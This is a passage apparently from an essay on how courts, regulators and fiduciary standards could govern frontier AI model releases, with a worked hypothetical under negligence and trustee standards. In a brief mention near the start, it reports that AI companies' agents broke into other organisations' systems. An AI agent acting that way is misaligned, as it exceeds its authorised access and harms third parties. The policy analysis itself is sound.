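A regulator avoids most of these problems. It can act without having been harmed itself, demand documents before anything goes wrong, and hire people who understand the tests. But it has only the powers a legislature gives it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Bot Mutiny reports that in October it demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission has no power to approve a model before release. Both companies support a comprehensive federal bill, according to Barmann, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November.

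Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. The Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, though legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

In California, only the attorney general can collect penalties under SB 53, so a hospital or campaign group that spots a breach has to persuade him to sue. The agreement that AI companies signed at the White House in September has no enforcer, and EconoTimes notes that it sets no deadlines or sanctions.

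### Which remedies could come in time

Suppose a developer plans to publish, in ten days, the weights of the model that endangers hospitals. No court can recall the weights once they are published, so a remedy has to take effect before then.

An injunction is the obvious remedy. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day or two, and a longer one after a hearing, if the plaintiffs will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. The hospital could easily show such harm, but it would struggle to learn of the danger within ten days because the developer has the test results. Even a fully informed plaintiff may not get a quick decision. Musk's request to stop OpenAI's restructuring took about three months. Courts also usually require private plaintiffs, though generally not state governments, to post a bond in case the order turns out to be wrong. A judge who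 thought a delay would cost $20 billion might set the bond far higher than a hospital could afford.

Under nuisance law, a court can issue a related order, abatement, which can make the defendant pay to remove a danger. After several Californian cities and counties sued, courts found that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards dealing with it. A court could similarly make a developer pay for hospitals to update their computers. This would protect the hospitals even after a release, if the updates were finished before the intruders arrived.

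A court-appointed monitor is better placed to learn about a danger. In 2013, after finding that Apple had conspired to fix the price of e-books, a federal judge appointed a lawyer to check the company's compliance with competition law. Apple objected to his fees and tried to have him removed, but he stayed for two years. A monitor at an AI developer would see the hospital tests before the release and could report directly to the judge. But courts usually appoint a monitor only after a company has lost or settled a case. Florida's request for outside oversight of OpenAI's new models would put this safeguard in place earlier, and a legislature could make a monitor a condition of developing such models.

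Courts can also remove trustees and, in some circumstances, directors. Removal takes months unless a judge suspends them in the meantime, so it would probably come too late for the release in ten days, but it could affect every later release. Its value depends on who replaces them, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that they could undo a change in leadership.

Surrender of gains, the remedy in *Meinhard v. Salmon*, does not require a loss. If the developer earned an extra $40 million by releasing the model without warning, a court could take the money even if no hospital had yet suffered an attack. The remedy can prevent a breach only by removing the reason to commit one, and only if the company expects to be caught. Calculating the gain can also be contentious. Musk's expert witness attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value, about 3,500 times the amount given, to $38 million in gifts,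 and was still explaining the calculation when the verdict arrived.

Damages come last among the remedies because they cannot reopen an emergency department on the night it loses its computers. They still matter to a hospital with an $80 million loss, and the prospect of paying them should make a developer more careful.

### Letting the public sue

Only public officials could enforce the duty before a release, and they can be busy, timid or friendly with the company. A legislature could therefore also let members of the public sue, as the US Clean Water Act does. Under that Act, people affected by illegal pollution can sue the polluter after giving the government 60 days' notice so that it can act first. Penalties go to the Treasury, and a successful plaintiff can recover legal costs.

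A broader right to sue can be abused. California's unfair-competition law used to let anyone sue on the public's behalf without having lost anything. In the early 2000s, the Trevor Law Group used it against hundreds of small businesses, many of them car repair shops, over minor violations, and offered to settle for cash. Voters responded in 2004 by adopting the rule that Public Citizen and its allies now have to satisfy.

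The temptation would be much greater with frontier AI. If a three-month delay costs a developer $20 billion, a plaintiff with a 5 per cent chance of causing that delay poses an expected cost of $1 billion. The company might pay the plaintiff a large sum to drop the case, and the public would get nothing. Competitors would also be tempted to sue.

Lawsuits can also discourage developers from slowing down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down. A developer could therefore be sued both for moving too fast and for agreeing with competitors to slow down.

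These risks justify a narrow right to sue, not the absence of one. A workable version might have these limits:

- Plaintiffs could sue only over specific failures that a court can check, such as skipping a required test, ignoring the company's own stopping rule or not sending a warning.
- They would notify the attorney general first, who could take over the case. The notice period would have to be days, because 60 days is longer than the whole warning in many cases.
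- They could win an order and reasonable legal costs, but no damages or share of a penalty.
- A judge would have to approve any settlement, including payments to the plaintiffs or their lawyers.

Removing the financial reward for suing would deter firms like the Trevor Law Group, but it would also leave fewer people willing to sue, and it would not help the hospital that has never heard of the test. The developer's employees are the most likely to know about such a test. Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government, an insider files her complaint in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate before the company hears about it. A version for AI could send an employee's complaint and the test results to the attorney general and a judge on the same day, and let the judge delay the release for a week or two while experts review them. The employee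 would need protection from dismissal, and the state would need experts ready to start that day.

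## One release decision judged under each standard

A judge, regulator or board with the power to delay a release has to decide whether the delay would do more good than harm. In this invented case, a developer can release a model now or spend three months adding safeguards. The figures are separate from those in the earlier hospital examples.

- Waiting would cost the developer $900 million in profit.
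- The safeguards would cut the chance that the model causes a $200 billion harm from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.
- The company could pay at most $20 billion in damages.
- Users would lose $1.2 billion of benefit while they waited. They would also suffer a tenth of any harm, and people outside the company would suffer the rest.

Waiting cuts the risk by 1.5 percentage points, which reduces expected harm by 1.5 per cent of $200 billion, or $3 billion. It reduces the company's expected liability by only 1.5 per cent of $20 billion, or $300 million. Users bear a tenth of the harm, so waiting reduces their expected harm by $300 million and everyone else's by $2.7 billion.

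### The verdict under each standard

A board that cared only about stockholders' returns would release the model, because waiting costs them $900 million and saves them $300 million. If the board waited anyway, the business judgment rule would protect it. The board could also argue that a disaster would cost stockholders more than the damages. If they stood to lose $60 billion in all, including future business, waiting would save them 1.5 per cent of that, or $900 million, the same amount that it costs them. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, makes a similar criticism of the standard economic model in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, because the model counts a company's present assets and ignores the profits it would lose by going bankrupt.

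A fiduciary for users alone would also release the model, since withholding it would make users give up $1.2 billion to avoid $300 million of harm. A stricter duty of sole-interest loyalty would not help outsiders. It would keep the company's profit out of the decision, but here the users' own interests favour release.

The balancing rule for a PBC sets no weights, so an informed board without conflicts could decide either way. Even the release would probably pass the test, because a sensible person might approve releasing a model with a 98 per cent chance of causing no such harm.

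A trustee bound solely to the public would wait. She would ignore the company's profit but count users as members of the public, so waiting would avoid $3 billion of harm at a cost of $1.2 billion. Three months later she would decide again. If another three months would cut the risk from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent, waiting would avoid $500 million of harm at a cost of another $1.2 billion, so she would release the model. A trustee for outsiders alone would wait for as long as the risk kept falling, because outsiders lose nothing by waiting.

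Negligence law also favours waiting. Judges and economists often express reasonable care as a formula from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew rearranged the lines of some barges in New York harbour. The barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

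The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of its own loss. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so it had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

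The invented case supplies the numbers that Hand left out of his formula. The burden of waiting is $900 million, less than the $3 billion in expected harm that waiting would prevent, so releasing the model immediately would be negligent. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law should also count benefits to other people. Adding the users' $1.2 billion raises the burden to $2.1 billion, which is still less than $3 billion. A jury might never see this calculation, because California's standard instructions ask jurors how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

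| Standard | Cost of waiting that counts | Harm avoided that counts | Cut in risk that justifies waiting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder value | $900 million | $300 million | 4.5 points | Release |
| Loyalty to users only | $1.2 billion | $300 million | 6 points | Release |
| PBC balancing | All of it, with no set weights | All of it, with no set weights | None fixed | Either |
| Trustee for the public | $1.2 billion | $3 billion | 0.6 points | Wait |
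| Negligence | $900 million, or $2.1 billion with users' losses | $3 billion | 0.45 points, or 1.05 | Wait |

### The band of disagreement

The fourth column is the cost of waiting divided by the loss that counts under each standard. If lost profit is the only cost, waiting benefits society when it cuts the risk by more than 0.45 percentage points, because 0.45 per cent of $200 billion is $900 million. Stockholders can lose only $20 billion, so waiting benefits them only when it cuts the risk by more than 4.5 points. Any delay that cuts the risk by an amount between those figures is good for society and bad for stockholders. Counting users' losses raises the lower end of that range to 1.05 points. The hypothetical delay cuts the risk by 1.5 points, so it is within the range either way.

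Better safeguards would not move the developer out of the band. The risk is only 2 per cent, so even perfect safeguards would save stockholders just $400 million.

The band is this wide because the company can pay only $20 billion, a tenth of the harm. Trout chose that figure as the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, and thought in 2025 that such a bill might bankrupt some of the leading start-ups. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A company that could pay that much would gain financially from waiting at about 0.7 points, and the band would disappear for a company that could pay the full $200 billion.

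A court might not order the company to pay, even if it has the money. Victims have to prove that the model caused their losses, and negligence law does not compensate many purely financial losses. If they could recover only $50 billion, waiting would save even the richest developer $750 million, so its stockholders would still prefer an immediate release.

### Changing the inputs

The table shows the verdicts when one part of the case changes.

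| Standard | Experts disagree about the risk | A rival releases anyway | The harm is $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder value | Release | Release | Release |
| Loyalty to users only | Release | Release | Wait |
| PBC balancing | Either | Either | Either, though release is harder to defend |
| Trustee for the public | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Negligence | Depends on whether users' losses count | Probably release | Wait |

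A real board would not know that the risk was 2 per cent. Suppose one expert thinks waiting would cut the risk from 2 to 0.5 per cent, another thinks it would cut it from 0.2 to 0.05 per cent, and the board considers them equally likely to be right. The average cut is 0.825 percentage points, which avoids an expected $1.65 billion of harm. The trustee would still wait. A court applying the Hand formula would find that the harm avoided exceeds the lost profit but not the $2.1 billion total that includes users' losses.

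The board could also test the model for two more weeks. Suppose this would show for certain which expert was right and would cost the company and its users about $320 million. Without the test, a board that counted all the costs would release the model. The test has an even chance of showing that the first expert is right, in which case waiting brings a net gain of $900 million. The test is therefore worth $450 million on average, more than it costs. A duty to seek out information can clearly require the test even though the release decision itself is close.

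The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with dangers that current science cannot predict, because no court could name a precaution the company should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In a 2014 case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

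**A rival that releases anyway.** Suppose a rival will release an equally capable model next week. Criminals could use that model instead, so waiting might cut the risk by only 0.3 points, worth $600 million. Users could also switch to it, so they might lose only $200 million. The trustee would still wait, but the Hand formula would no longer require it, because the $900 million burden exceeds the $600 million in harm avoided.

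The trustee might be persuaded that the developer needs to stay competitive to make the whole industry safer. That may be true, but a board could use the argument to justify every release, so she should ask for evidence, such as the competitor's release date and what its model can do.

The developer would have to show that waiting would achieve little. Showing that no other developer waits would not be enough, just as industry custom did not excuse the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.

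Trout thinks the race for market share may distort developers' decisions at least as much as their inability to pay. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company will not slow down alone. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that the company did delay training its next model in November and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A law that made both developers in the example wait would restore the full cut of 1.5 points.

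If the harm were $2 trillion, more than any company could pay, waiting would avoid $30 billion of expected harm but still save stockholders only $300 million. The band would run from 0.045 to 4.5 points. Users' share of the harm avoided would be $3 billion, so a fiduciary for users would now wait.

Negligence law gives even a company with limited assets some reason to be careful, because a careful company owes no damages. In the original case, if a court accepted the safeguards as reasonable, waiting would save the company its whole expected liability of $400 million, which is more than $300 million but still too little to justify the delay.

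Ramakrishnan gives an example in which the incentive is strong enough. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 per cent risk of the same $200 billion harm. It can spend $10 million to cut the risk to 1 per cent, $50 million to cut it to 0.5 per cent, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1 per cent. If it were liable for any harm however careful it was, the first option would be cheapest, at $10 million plus an expected loss of $50 million. If courts accepted the second option as reasonable care, the company would choose it, because its total cost would be $50 million. If courts required the third option, the company would do better to spend $10 million and risk liability, because $60 million is less than $200 million, although Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law encourages the third option too.

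Ramakrishnan warns that after an accident, a company facing a bill it cannot pay may take further risks, because only a large profit could save it.

Insurance alone would not close the gap. An insurer covering the $20 billion would charge at least $400 million without the safeguards and $100 million with them, so waiting would still save the company only $300 million. Insurance may also be hard to find. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

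Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium for disasters that private insurers cannot cover. For the remaining $180 billion in the original case, a fair premium would be $3.6 billion without the safeguards and $900 million with them. Waiting would then save the company $3 billion in all, so it would wait. But the government would have to estimate the risk, and it might estimate it no better than the two experts did.

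Comparing costs does not work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to sue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". For dangers on that scale, a legislature would do better to set a maximum risk in advance. For catastrophes that courts would survive, Ramakrishnan suggests considering personal liability for directors whose company did not employ independent investigators or omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used.

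### Who could challenge the decision

If the board releases the model immediately, there is a 98 per cent chance that the harm never happens and nobody has damages to claim. If it does happen, the victims can sue for negligence, but $20 billion would cover only a tenth of their $200 billion in losses.

Before the release, the people with the best legal position mostly want it to go ahead, because stockholders and users both gain from it. In a listed PBC, a stockholder who objected would need $2 million in shares to sue and would face the lenient balancing test. The outsiders, who would bear $2.7 billion of the $3 billion in avoidable harm, could do very little.

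A public trustee who wrongly approved the release would be easier to challenge if she ran a charity, because an attorney general could act against her.

### What the record should contain

A court or regulator reviewing the decision would need a record that the company made before the release, containing:

- the estimated risk with and without the safeguards, the range of disagreement, and who made the estimates;
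- the cost of waiting, calculated or checked by someone whose pay does not depend on the release;
- the harm to stockholders, users and everyone else, listed separately;
- which of these the board counted, and why;
- any evidence that a competitor would release a similar model;
- the result that would have changed the board's mind.

Companies are least likely to publish the figure for harm to everyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about risks to the public and calls for a second prospectus.

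The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, have sued OpenAI. According to Ramakrishnan, they allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a model one day before Google's. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. A dated record of the tests it planned and the tests it ran would do much to settle the dispute.

Like safety tests, such a record can help victims prove their case. A memo showing that the board refused to spend $900 million to avoid $3 billion of harm could expose the company to punitive damages. Because this risk gives developers a reason not to keep a record, a statute would have to require one before every release and penalise any developer without one.
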